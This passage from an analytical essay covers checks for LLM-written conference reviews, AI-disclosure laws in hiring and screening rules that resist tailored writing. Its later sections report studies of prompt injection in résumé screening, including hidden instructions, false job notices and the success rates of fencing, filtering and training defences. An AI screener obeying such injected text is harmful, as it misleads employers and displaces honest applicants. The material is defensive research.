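| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written (randomly assigned reviewers) | 48.2% | 35.4% |

ICML did not punish anyone for the flagged reviews under Policy B, which allows some uses of an LLM.

In the survey, the violation rate for Policy A was 22.5%, whereas ICML's check caught 506 reviewers, fewer than 5% of those assigned to the policy. The survey rate excludes those 506, because Kim and colleagues didn't survey them. Respondents were also, on average, better reviewers than the whole pool, since 41% had won ICML's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this raised the rate only to 23.3%, but people who broke the rules may still have been less willing to answer.

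Pangram's figures suggest even more AI use, since it classed only about half of the reviews under Policy A as human-written. But these figures probably overstate how often an AI judged a paper. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which five detectors often labelled human-written reviews as AI text after an LLM had polished them. Polishing breaks Policy A, but a person still judges the paper, so authors have little reason to write for an AI.

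The difference between the two groups is more reliable than either figure alone, because a detector's mistakes should affect both groups similarly. Being assigned to Policy A raised the share of human-written reviews by about 13 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also took the papers that allowed Policy B and moved a random tenth of them to Policy A. In their sample, Pangram classed 58.8% of the moved papers' reviews as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers that stayed under B. Authors under Policy A therefore got more human-written reviews, though far fewer than they were promised.

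Some reviewers under Policy B handed part of the judging to an LLM. Of those surveyed, 14.8% had asked one to identify strengths or weaknesses, and 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review. Reviewers who admitted to questionable uses often blamed their workload or said the limits were unclear. One said an LLM had sometimes influenced the final judgement.

### The dispute over similar checks at NeurIPS

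NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, also put hidden prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Its rules ban reviewers from uploading papers to outside chatbots because submissions are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the complaints that followed.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He had found hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed that the authors had put it there and recommended rejection. He withdrew the accusation after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. He worries that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

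Auer's mistake was reasonable, since some authors do hide instructions in their papers and conferences forbid it. It could also harm authors. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, one author's hidden instruction can lead to the rejection of every paper by any of that paper's authors, including those who did not know about it. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but this could not help authors whose reviewers never asked. Warning all reviewers in advance that the organisers might add text would protect more authors, though it would make the check less of a surprise.

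Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same request in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own. She called the approach a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. If every paper asked for the same phrases, ICML's error rate would not apply to NeurIPS, because a reviewer who often used those phrases anyway could produce a false match in every review. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the check less effective.

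Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped develop the method and led ICML's check, defended the approach as "viable and feasible". He pointed to the hundreds of reviewers it had caught and said researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, several respondents also praised ICML's check, but the most common view was that any policy on LLMs would be extremely hard to enforce.

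Shah's reply is a good answer to doubts about whether the check works, but it doesn't address Auer's objection that the check damages trust. That objection is weaker at ICML because the reviewers ICML punished had agreed in advance not to use LLMs. Authors also have to trust reviewers, and those who required Policy A had no other way to find out whether reviewers were keeping their word. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results from its own check.

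### Whether authors still gain by writing for an AI

A check can reduce the benefit of writing for an AI by removing AI-written reviews and by discouraging reviewers from producing them. Removing reviews had a small effect at ICML. Deleting 1.5% of the reviews under Policy A lowers p by at most 0.015. In the earlier example, that would reduce the average gain from rewriting a paper by less than 0.02 points out of 10.

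Deterrence could matter much more, since reviewers now know that they and their co-authors could lose a paper if they paste in an LLM's text. But nobody has measured it. The experiment by Kim and colleagues compared a ban backed by penalties with a policy that allowed some AI use, so it can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the ban. Many reviewers seem to obey rules without being forced to. Among those who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned the policy.

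Other reviewers may respond to a check by using LLMs in ways it does not detect. The survey shows that a lot of undetected use remained at ICML, but it does not show whether the check led any reviewers to hide their use. If it did, authors would face about the same probability p of an AI reader as before, but have less evidence for estimating it. The low number of flagged reviews could then mislead them into thinking AI readers are rare.

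The kind of LLM use that remains also matters. If an author who allowed Policy B estimated p from the 14.8% of reviewers who asked an LLM about strengths and weaknesses, the estimate would be below both of the earlier thresholds for rewriting a paper, 0.19 and 0.25. If the author instead used the 36.5% who reported any banned use, it would be above both. The lower figure is more relevant because it describes reviewers who asked an LLM to judge the paper, but some of them may have asked only after reaching their own view.

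Review scores could provide more direct evidence. If authors who allowed Policy B had successfully written for AI reviewers, moving their papers to Policy A should have lowered their scores. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference. The average score was 3.31 for the moved papers and 3.32 for the others, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. This makes a large overall benefit from tailoring unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for the authors who tried it. Suppose a third of authors had tailored their papers, tailoring raised an AI's score by half a point, and Policy B increased the share of reviews in which an AI judged the paper by ten percentage points. The average score would have risen by less than 0.02, well within the experiment's margin of error of about 0.04.

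The check could not have changed how these authors wrote, because it became public only after they had submitted their papers. Any effect on tailoring could appear only at later conferences, where authors know that organisers may be checking.

Some conferences instead ask reviewers to disclose their AI use. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited use, but reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must say so and submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The organisers can then compare the original assessment with the final review to see whether the reviewer's opinion changed, provided the reviewer was honest about the original.

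NeurIPS has set up an experiment in which consenting reviewers use an LLM provided by the conference for some papers and none for others. Authors must also consent, and the system records every exchange with the LLM. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) warns reviewers who may use this LLM that authors may have adjusted their text to get favourable responses from it, and asks them not to let this disadvantage people who wrote for human readers. The records could show how often reviewers ask an LLM for a verdict and how often they adopt it, which would give authors a much better basis for estimating p. However, reviewers who agree to be recorded may use LLMs differently from those who would rather hide their use.

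## Laws that require telling people an AI is involved

Unlike authors at ICML, job applicants rarely get to choose how much AI use to accept, but some laws now require employers to tell them when software helps to judge them. Learning that an employer uses an AI changes p, the applicant's estimate of the chance of an AI reader. An employer can also disclose what the AI looks for, which changes what the applicant writes for it, and whether a person also reads the application, which helps the applicant judge how likely someone is to notice a trick that works on the AI.

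### What four laws require

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires the most detail in advance. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must notify them at least ten business days before using it. This applies only to candidates who live in the city, the law firm Flaster Greenberg points out. The notice must list the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Candidates may request an alternative process or ask in writing what data the tool collects and from where. Under the city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (DCWP, 2023), employers must also publish information about a yearly bias audit of the tool. The city set enforcement to start on 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

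Illinois and the European Union require less detail in advance. Since January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have required employers to give notice that they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions. The statute refers to notice for employees and leaves the timing to state rules. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, and employers that use one to make or support decisions about people must tell them. After a decision that seriously affects them, people can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

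Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies when an automated tool's output, such as a score or ranking, "materially influences" a decision about a job, a loan, housing or a few other important matters. Employers must give notice before they use the tool, but a prominent public posting near the point of application is enough.

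Rejected applicants in Colorado get more information. Within 30 days, the employer must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to ask for its name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The employer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant it is doing so.

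*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes for recruiters the detailed rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November. If someone at the employer looks at an AI's score before or during a decision, the state presumes that the score mattered. A manager who also interviews candidates and reviews their work samples can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of that review, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

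| Law | That an AI is used | What it looks for | Whether a person also reads | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Ten business days before use | Qualifications and characteristics, ten business days before use | Not required | Enforcement since July 2023 |
| Illinois | Required; timing left to state rules | Not required | Not required | In force since January 2026 |
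| EU | Required | Main elements of a serious decision, afterwards on request | The AI's role, afterwards on request | Delay agreed in May 2026 |
| Colorado | Before use; a public posting is enough | Kinds of data used, on request after a rejection | The AI's role, within 30 days of a rejection | Starts 1 January 2027 |

It is unclear when Colorado will start enforcing its law. Staney reports that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. But LawFuel, a legal news site, describes a stay on the original 2024 law, so the order may not cover the law that replaced it. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding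 and asked for at least twelve months to comply. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, though Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the two have very different thresholds.

### What applicants can infer from a notice

Under a notice law, the absence of a notice is also evidence that no AI is judging. Suppose an applicant believes that half of all employers leave the judging to an AI, so p is 0.5. If 90% of the employers using AI obey the law, an applicant who sees no notice should lower p to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. In the earlier two-reader example, visible tailoring is worthwhile only when p is above 0.375, so this applicant would stop tailoring. If only 20% obey, p falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the applicant should keep tailoring. Weak enforcement therefore affects what people write even to employers that use no AI.

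In Colorado, the lack of a notice is weaker evidence that no AI was involved, because the law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. For example, a recruiter might read only an AI's two-line summary of each application letter, leaving the AI as the only reader of the full text. The employer would apparently still owe applicants no notice, provided that the summary contained no score, recommendation or other inference that influenced the decision.

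A notice can also be too broad to be useful. A single notice on a careers page can cover jobs where an AI rejects most applicants and jobs where a recruiter reads every application and glances at a score. Colorado's presumption gives cautious employers a reason to post such a notice for every job. Applicants who see it learn that an AI is probably involved, but not whether it decides alone.

That missing fact matters most to someone who is considering hidden text. In the two-reader example, if an AI decides alone, hidden text raises the chance of acceptance from 0.3 to 0.6, a gain of 0.25 after its cost. If a person reads every letter that the AI passes and finds hidden text half the time, the applicant just loses the cost of 0.05. Let q be the applicant's estimate of the chance that the AI decides alone. The expected gain is

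0.25q − 0.05(1 − q) = 0.3q − 0.05

which is positive when q is above 1/6. An applicant who knows only that the employer uses an AI could easily suspect that much. If the employer added, truthfully, that a person reads every application the AI passes, hidden text would no longer be worthwhile. None of the four laws requires employers to say this in advance, although it would reveal nothing about how the AI scores people.

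Colorado's right to human review is a weaker deterrent. Suppose the AI decides alone, every rejected applicant asks for a review, and the reviewer can still offer the job. A plain letter then succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a letter with hidden text with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. After subtracting 0.05 for the drawbacks of hidden text, the gain from using it falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Some gain remains because the reviewer never sees the letters that the AI accepted. In practice the job may be gone before the review ends, since Staney reports that employers have 45 days to finish it.

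Applicants who know only that an AI will judge them have to guess what it assesses, and the AI assessment effect suggests that many will present themselves as more analytical. New York's list of qualifications and characteristics could correct that guess, for example by telling applicants that the tool assesses teamwork and customer service. But they still wouldn't know how to write about those subjects, because the list doesn't say whether the tool counts keywords or uses an LLM to interpret whole answers.

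A notice can accurately say that an AI is used and still lead people to overestimate the chance that an AI will read their words. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. A chatbot interviews candidates, a translation step removes some grammar and spelling errors, and separate software then scores each answer on its own. In some cases, outside human assessors do the scoring instead, and they see the whole interview. Recruiters could not see whether a score came from the software or a person, and candidates were told only that an AI would evaluate them. A candidate who believed this might not bother to correct mistakes or keep their answers consistent, and could lose marks from a human assessor as a result.

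### Whether disclosure invites gaming

The usual argument for secrecy is that applicants will use whatever they learn to game the system. The company behind the FICO credit score keeps its exact formula secret for this reason. The argument is strongest for details of the scoring rule, such as a phrase that earns extra points, because everyone can add the phrase once they know it. It is weaker against telling applicants whether an AI or a person will read their letters. Many applicants already suspect an AI and tailor their letters to it, and some of them would stop if they knew a person would read them.

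Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, question the motives of organisations that make this argument. In a principal-agent problem, an agent who is supposed to serve a principal's interests pursues other goals that the principal can't observe. The paper treats the public as the principal and the organisations that judge people as its agents. An employer might say it keeps a tool secret to prevent gaming when it mainly wants to hide that the tool is biased or carelessly made. The paper opens with the example of a CV-screening system that Amazon developed, which systematically disadvantaged women.

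They also define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behaviour that brings people unwarranted success. Becoming better qualified or avoiding an unjustified rejection doesn't count. They accept that real gaming wastes effort and leads to worse decisions, so they propose giving different audiences different information. The public can judge a tool by its error rates, which don't help an applicant raise a score. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more. New York's published bias audits already partly follow this approach.

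This is a good argument for publishing error rates and facts about training data. It is harder to apply to a private employer's scoring rule, because the employer bears much of the cost of a bad hire and so has a genuine reason to worry about applicants gaming the rule. The claim that a private employer acts for the public also needs more defence than the same claim about a government agency or a university.

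*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a firm can gain from publishing its hiring rule even though applicants will game it. In its model, the firm wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent. It can see one feature that takes effort to acquire and makes people more productive, such as education, and another that predicts talent but has no effect on the work, such as wearing glasses. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know which trait the firm uses to predict talent. Once the rule is public, they all copy that trait easily, and it stops predicting talent.

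In an example with invented numbers that satisfy the model's assumptions, half of 100 applicants are talented. The job pays 1. A talented worker produces 1.6, an untalented one produces nothing, and a degree adds 0.3 to either. A degree costs a talented person 0.5 and anyone else 1.2. Of the talented applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the others.

| | Secret rule | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
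| People who get a degree | None | 50 talented |
| People the firm hires | 40 talented, 10 others | 50 talented |
| Firm's profit | 14 | 45 |
| Applicants' wages minus the cost of degrees | 50 | 25 |

When the hiring rule is secret, a talented applicant has an 80% chance of getting the job without a degree, so a degree isn't worth its cost of 0.5. When the rule is public and everyone wears glasses, only a degree can set the talented apart. The firm gains because it avoids the untalented and hires more productive people. Applicants lose overall, including the talented as a group, whose total payoff falls from 40 to 25. If a degree cost the talented 1.1 instead, nobody would get one. The firm could no longer tell who was talented and would hire nobody, so making the rule public would hurt both the firm and the applicants.

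Wang and colleagues find that openness generally helps the firm when talented people can acquire a useful feature much more easily than others. It can also help when they have only a modest advantage, if the feature raises productivity enough. A trait that predicts talent well can strengthen the case for openness, because talented people who can rely on that trait have less reason to study.

Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which both the firm and its applicants gain when the hiring rule is made public, but it seems to conflict with their own model. When the rule is secret, only some talented people study for a degree, and the firm hires everyone who does. When the rule is public, everyone studies and gets hired. Talented people are equally well off either way, so applicants as a group can gain only if the less talented are better off studying and being hired than they were not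 studying. But the firm would have hired them with a degree under the secret rule too, so they would already have been studying.

The model also assumes that nobody can fake the useful feature. This is reasonable for a degree the employer checks, but less so for experience an applicant describes in a letter. If a public rule rewards a convincing description of leadership, an LLM can write one for every applicant. Wang and colleagues' result therefore supports openness mainly for employers that verify what applicants write. It also applies to a rule published in full, including the trait and the odds of getting hired, while New York requires only a list of what the tool assesses.

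### Who still applies

Telling people about an AI can also change who applies, as it did in the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, but none of these models includes this effect. The 1,191 participants, all in the UK, first added numbers in a timed task and chose whether to earn a fixed amount per correct answer or compete for a higher rate. Those who chose to compete counted as competitive. Everyone then answered three questions about their motivation, strategy and performance, as if applying for a job.

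For each of four ways of scoring these answers, participants chose between a guaranteed £4 and applying. An application paid £16 if it ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, so applying had the higher expected payout for anyone with more than a 25% chance of ranking first. The ranking included all four applications even if their writers chose the £4, so participants didn't need to guess who else would apply.

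| Who gives the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.39% | 33.11% |
| A person who has seen ChatGPT's score | 31.02% | 32.44% |
| ChatGPT, after seeing a person's score | 29.83% | 30.95% |
| ChatGPT | 28.81% | 29.95% |

The drop in applications when ChatGPT scored alone was statistically significant for both sexes, though only barely for men. When a person made the final decision with ChatGPT's advice, neither sex applied significantly less often than with a person alone. This suggests that an employer using AI only as an adviser would lose fewer applicants by saying so than by posting a general notice that it uses AI.

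Irlenbusch and colleagues describe non-competitive women as the group most deterred by AI, but their figures don't clearly support this. With ChatGPT as the only judge, the application rate fell from 23.40% to 19.21% among non-competitive women and from 20.32% to 15.83% among non-competitive men. The men's drop was slightly larger, and they applied less often than the women whether or not ChatGPT was the only judge. Women's larger overall drop came from the competitive group, where women's applications fell from 55.43% to 50.00%, a difference that could be due to chance, while men's barely changed.

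There is better evidence that people misjudged how ChatGPT would score them. Non-competitive women expected an average of 5.86 out of 10 and got 6.24, while competitive men expected 6.76 and got 4.71. So a notice that says only that an AI is involved may discourage some people who would score well and do little to discourage others who would score badly. Telling applicants the AI's scoring criteria might help both groups judge their chances, but the experiment didn't test this.

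The effect in real job markets could be smaller or even reversed. Participants considered all four arrangements in turn, which probably made the judge more noticeable than a line on a careers page would. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite field experiments in technology recruitment by Avery and colleagues, in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. Many of those women expected an AI to be less biased than a human recruiter.

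## Screening rules meant to withstand tailored writing

Notice laws change what applicants know about the reader. An employer can also change how it screens applications, so that tailored writing gives applicants less of an advantage regardless of what they believe about the reader.

### Polishing every résumé

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, studied what happens when some applicants have better writing tools than others. They asked several LLMs to improve 50 résumés from people in the advertised occupation and 50 from people in other occupations. They scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in a job advertisement. For a product manager job, the better models, such as GPT-4o, raised the unqualified applicants' scores to about the level of the qualified applicants' original résumés.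 Cheaper models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, raised them much less. Rewriting a résumé a second time with the same model changed little.

Under the *two-ticket scheme*, the employer runs each submission through its own LLM, scores both versions and uses the higher score. Applicants who have already used a strong model gain little from this, because a second rewrite barely improves a résumé, while those who wrote theirs unaided get the same polish for free.

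In the model behind the scheme, a résumé has fundamental features, such as years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary. An LLM keeps the fundamentals and replaces the style with a random draw that depends only on the LLM. Suppose an applicant's original résumé would fail. The applicant's own tool produces a passing version with probability a, and the employer's tool does so with probability h. The applicant's chance of acceptance is then

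1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

If a is 0.6 for people with a strong tool and 0.2 for people with a weak one, the gap in their chances is 0.4 without the scheme. Under the scheme with h = 0.5, their chances become 0.8 and 0.6, and the gap falls to 0.2. In general, the scheme multiplies the gap by 1 − h.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens the gap and never lowers a qualified applicant's chances, if the employer can keep the same bar. The employer in their model accepts as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. If the employer's LLM were stronger than any applicant's, its rewrites might lift unqualified people over the bar, and the employer would then have to raise the bar for everyone. The employer can avoid this problem by using an LLM no stronger than the best one applicants use.

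The employer could also rewrite each résumé many times and keep the best score. The influence of the applicant's tool then shrinks exponentially with the number of rewrites. But the proof requires the employer's LLM to be at least as strong as the best one applicants use, so both guarantees hold only if the two LLMs are equally strong. And if the passing score doesn't exclude every unqualified applicant, each extra rewrite gives an unqualified applicant another small chance of passing.

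The researchers tested the basic scheme on 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. A résumé counted as qualified if its occupation matched the job. A random half of the applicants had GPT-4o, the model the employer used, and the rest had a weaker tool or none. The table gives the share of qualified applicants the employer accepted and the gap, in percentage points, between applicants with GPT-4o and the rest.

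| Job and weaker group's tool | Accepted, usual screening | Accepted, two tickets | Gap, usual screening | Gap, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager, no LLM | 11% | 14% | 10 | 5 |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 | 8 |
| Project manager, GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 | 3 |
| Designer, no LLM | 22% | 38% | 27 | 1 |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 | 8 |
| Designer, GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 | −1 |

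Designers with no LLM benefited most. Since the groups were equal in size, the figures imply that the scheme raised their acceptance rate from about 9% to 38%, while the rate for designers with GPT-4o rose only from about 36% to 39%. The scheme made little difference when the weaker group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, so a good free chatbot gives applicants much of the same benefit. A bigger problem remained, because the employer still rejected at least 86% of the qualified project managers. A program that compares words could not accept many more of them without letting in unqualified people.

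Applicants in the model don't know the scoring program or the bar, but they do know which version of their résumé would score higher. People who don't know whether a program or a person will read the résumé can hardly know that. The scheme should still help them, because someone who wrote for a person gets a version suited to the AI anyway. It also weakens the incentive to tailor. In the earlier two-reader example, suppose the employer's rewrite works as well as the applicant's and counts as a separate try. Tailoring then raises the chance that the AI accepts the letter from 0.6 to about 0.771, instead of from 0.3 to 0.6. Tailoring still costs 0.05 whoever reads the letter, and still lowers a person's chance of accepting it by 0.1. If p is the chance of an AI reader, the expected gain is

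0.171p − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.271p − 0.15

which is positive only when p is above about 0.55, instead of 0.375.

The scheme doesn't protect against hidden text, since the employer still scores the original. It also doesn't expose invented experience, which a faithful rewrite would preserve and a less faithful one could add to. Cohen and colleagues told their models not to add facts, but checked only a sample of the results by hand.

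### Giving less weight to what applicants can inflate

An employer can also rely less on the text. In 2022 the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showed that a decision-maker who commits to a linear rule, one that adds up weighted inputs, should underuse data that people can manipulate. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* builds on their result.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Let x be an applicant's skill, with a standard deviation of 1. The score of the applicant's letter is x plus an amount of inflation, e. The employer estimates skill by multiplying the score by a weight b and adding a constant. Each point of inflation therefore earns the applicant b, and it costs e²/(2θ) in total, where θ is the applicant's ability to game. This ability also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to skill. The best response is e = bθ, and the employer's average squared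 error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from ignoring some real skill, and the second is the error from mistaking gaming ability for skill. An employer that keeps refitting its rule to the letters it receives ends up with a weight of b = 0.68 and an error of 0.32. If it commits to b = 0.59 instead, the error falls to 0.29, because applicants inflate less and the letters become more informative. The employer can't reach 0.59 by refitting, because a higher weight would better fit the letters applicants write for that rule. As in performative prediction, the stable rule that refitting leads to has a higher error than the optimal rule.

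If people differ more in their ability to game, the text should get even less weight. When the standard deviation of θ is 10, the best b is only 0.16.

Uncertainty about the reader can help or hurt the employer. Suppose all applicants see an even chance that the reader will be an AI applying this rule or a person who would ignore the inflation. They then inflate half as much, and the employer's best weight rises to 0.77. But suppose applicants are all equally able to game the rule. If they knew the reader, they would all inflate equally, and the employer could subtract the same amount from every score. If some expect an AI and others expect a person, the first group inflates more, and the employer mistakes a guess about the reader for skill. Neither Frankel and Kartik's result nor the newer model includes these differences in belief.

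*Screening AI-equipped applicants* proves that no rule, even one more sophisticated than a weighted sum, can separate skill from gaming once people differ enough in their ability to game. In its model, the employer sees each applicant's record, such as credentials and work history, but not a further quality x or the ability to manipulate, θ. Applicants submit a report r about x, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Claiming x or less is free, and claiming more costs c((r − x)/θ), where c rises ever more steeply. A job is worth 1 to every applicant.

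Take two applicants with the same record. Ann has the higher quality, while Ben is better at manipulation. Whatever rule the employer uses, Ann's chance of getting the job can exceed Ben's by at most

c((Ann's quality − Ben's quality) / (Ben's ability − Ann's ability))

With c(u) = u², if Ann leads Ben by one unit in quality but trails him by ten in manipulation ability, the rule can favour her by at most one percentage point. If it favoured her by more, Ben would find it worthwhile to submit the same report. As abilities spread out, this limit approaches zero for nearly every such pair. The best rule then ranks people almost entirely by their records. The researchers call this *strategic feature collapse*.

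Letters lose their value because people differ in their ability to manipulate them, not because AI improves everyone's polish. If that ability ranges evenly from 1 to k + 1, letters lose their value as k grows. If it ranges from k to k + 1, everyone improves equally as k grows, and the proof no longer applies because the employer can respond by asking for more. A chatbot that helped everyone equally would therefore do less damage than one that only some applicants know how to use well.

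Reports still have some value before the collapse is complete, and the researchers propose a *dual-track* rule that uses it. Applicants with strong records get in without a report. Some applicants with weaker records may submit one, but the standard is so high that only high-quality applicants with nearly the greatest ability to manipulate find it worth meeting. The employer slightly raises the cutoff for direct admission to make room for them.

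When manipulation ability varies widely, this simple rule captures nearly all the benefit that any rule could get from reports, but that benefit is small. In one example with quadratic costs, ranking by records alone yields a value of 1.375 per applicant, and reports add roughly 0.01/s, where s measures the spread of manipulation ability. At s = 10, they add about 0.001. The extra route also fails some of the people it might seem designed to help, because a highly capable applicant with a weak record and poor writing tools would still find the standard too hard to meet.

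These values measure welfare, which is the value of the people hired minus what applicants spend on manipulation. A private employer counts only the value of the people hired. When abilities vary widely, both aims lead to nearly the same hires, but the amount applicants spend can differ enormously. In one constructed example, an employer would hire the same people with or without requiring a demanding report. Those people spend almost the full value of the job on the report, yet the employer has no reason to drop it. This is worse than the social burden described earlier, where the higher bar at least kept unqualified people out. An employer that already knows it will interview someone because of their record could reduce this waste by not asking them for a cover letter.

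The evidence is proofs and simulations, with no data from real employers. In the proofs, the researchers assume that among people with the same record, skill at manipulation is unrelated to quality. They give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which could violate the assumption.

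Applicants in the model also know the rule in advance. This matters for the report route, because nobody can decide whether to meet an unknown standard. It matters less for direct admission, because people with a strong record gain nothing by guessing who will read their letter. However, the employer must be able to verify the record, and relying on it favours established workers over newcomers. This happened on Freelancer.com once anyone could produce a tailored letter.

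### Keeping instructions out of the résumé

Giving less weight to prose doesn't stop a hidden instruction from changing how the model applies the rule. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) is designed to prevent this by keeping a résumé's content separate from the employer's instructions. The program first removes text that a web browser would not display, cleans up disguised characters and blanks out phrases that look like instructions. It then puts the remaining text between two markers and tells the model that everything between them is data it must not obey. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't end the marked section early.

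Barach tested the parts separately on 72 artificial résumés with instructions added, most of them hidden.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Blanking out instructions only | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text only | 33.3% |
| All filters, no fence | 16.7% |
| Fence, no filters | 0% |

The filters failed when instructions used wording they did not recognise. The fence had a perfect result because the screener in the test was a short program, not an LLM, and it was designed to obey every instruction it recognised outside the fence and none inside it. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the fence only partly, so the test doesn't show how much protection the fence gives.

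The test also leaves out the most common kind of hidden text, a list of skills with no instructions to the model. A fence alone would still pass that list to the model as data to evaluate, which is what the applicant wants. Only the filter that removes undisplayed text would stop it. The filter is therefore more useful than the fence in most real cases, although the fence looks more useful in the table. The program does not yet handle PDFs or word-processor files, which offer other ways to hide text.

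None of the 32 clean résumés in the test triggered a warning. With so few résumés, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

Real models are harder to protect. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and asked LLMs to rate each person as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added one of four kinds of concealed or injected text to the profiles and counted an attack as successful if it raised the person's rating.

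The researchers tried two defences. The simpler one adds a rule to the prompt that anyone who tries to cheat is not a match. The other trains the model on 10,000 general examples in which the researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into a passage of text, so that it learns to point out the instruction instead of following it. These instructions are usually harmless, such as a request to list smartphone features, so the model has to notice that they are out of place. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

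| Added text | No defence | Prompt rule | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rate the person highly | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Keywords from the advertisement | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| False notice that the job needs no experience | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Average | 42.2% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 16.0% |

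False notices about the job were the hardest to stop. They state that the employer has dropped its requirements and that any applicant should count as a strong match. The rule against cheating barely affected them, and with both defences in place, two in five still worked.

The defences also made the model reject more honest applicants. Without any defence, it classed 46.2% of honest applicants as potential or strong matches. That share fell to 33.7% with the prompt rule, 35.9% with training and 26.8% with both. Using both defences reduced the number of honest applicants who passed by 42%.

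These losses matter more because hidden text is rare. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés, 1% of which contain hidden text, divided evenly among the four kinds. Using both defences would stop about 26 successful attacks and reject about 1,900 more honest applicants, or roughly 73 for each attack stopped. The employer could lower its standards to accept more applicants, but that might let some attacks through again. Removing hidden text before the model reads the résumé should harm honest applicants much less.

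It is harder to say how many of the extra rejections are mistakes, because Mu and colleagues compared the model's decisions with its earlier ones, not with a correct answer. Three people with hiring experience judged whether the profile matched the job in 61 pairs, and all three agreed on only 25. The attacks clearly did harm, though. Among people whom all three judges considered unsuitable, the models classed 5.3% as potential or strong matches without an attack and 42.2% with one.

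Results also varied widely between models and settings. Before any defence was added, about 95% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, compared with about 20% when the same model reasoned at length. An employer would have to test the model and settings it uses. The published figures cover models available in 2025.

Neither the fence nor the training depends on what applicants believe about the reader, because both act on the document after it arrives. But they don't address visible, truthful tailoring. Suppose a programmer changes "built data tools" to "built machine learning pipelines in Python" to match the advertisement's wording, and the new description is accurate. The sentence is visible to a recruiter and contains no instruction, so the fence correctly passes it to the model as evidence, and a model trained to find foreign instructions has none to find. A filter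 that blocked such sentences would penalise people for describing relevant experience. Visible lies also pass, and Barach leaves them out of scope because detecting them requires checking facts.

### An AI screen followed by a person

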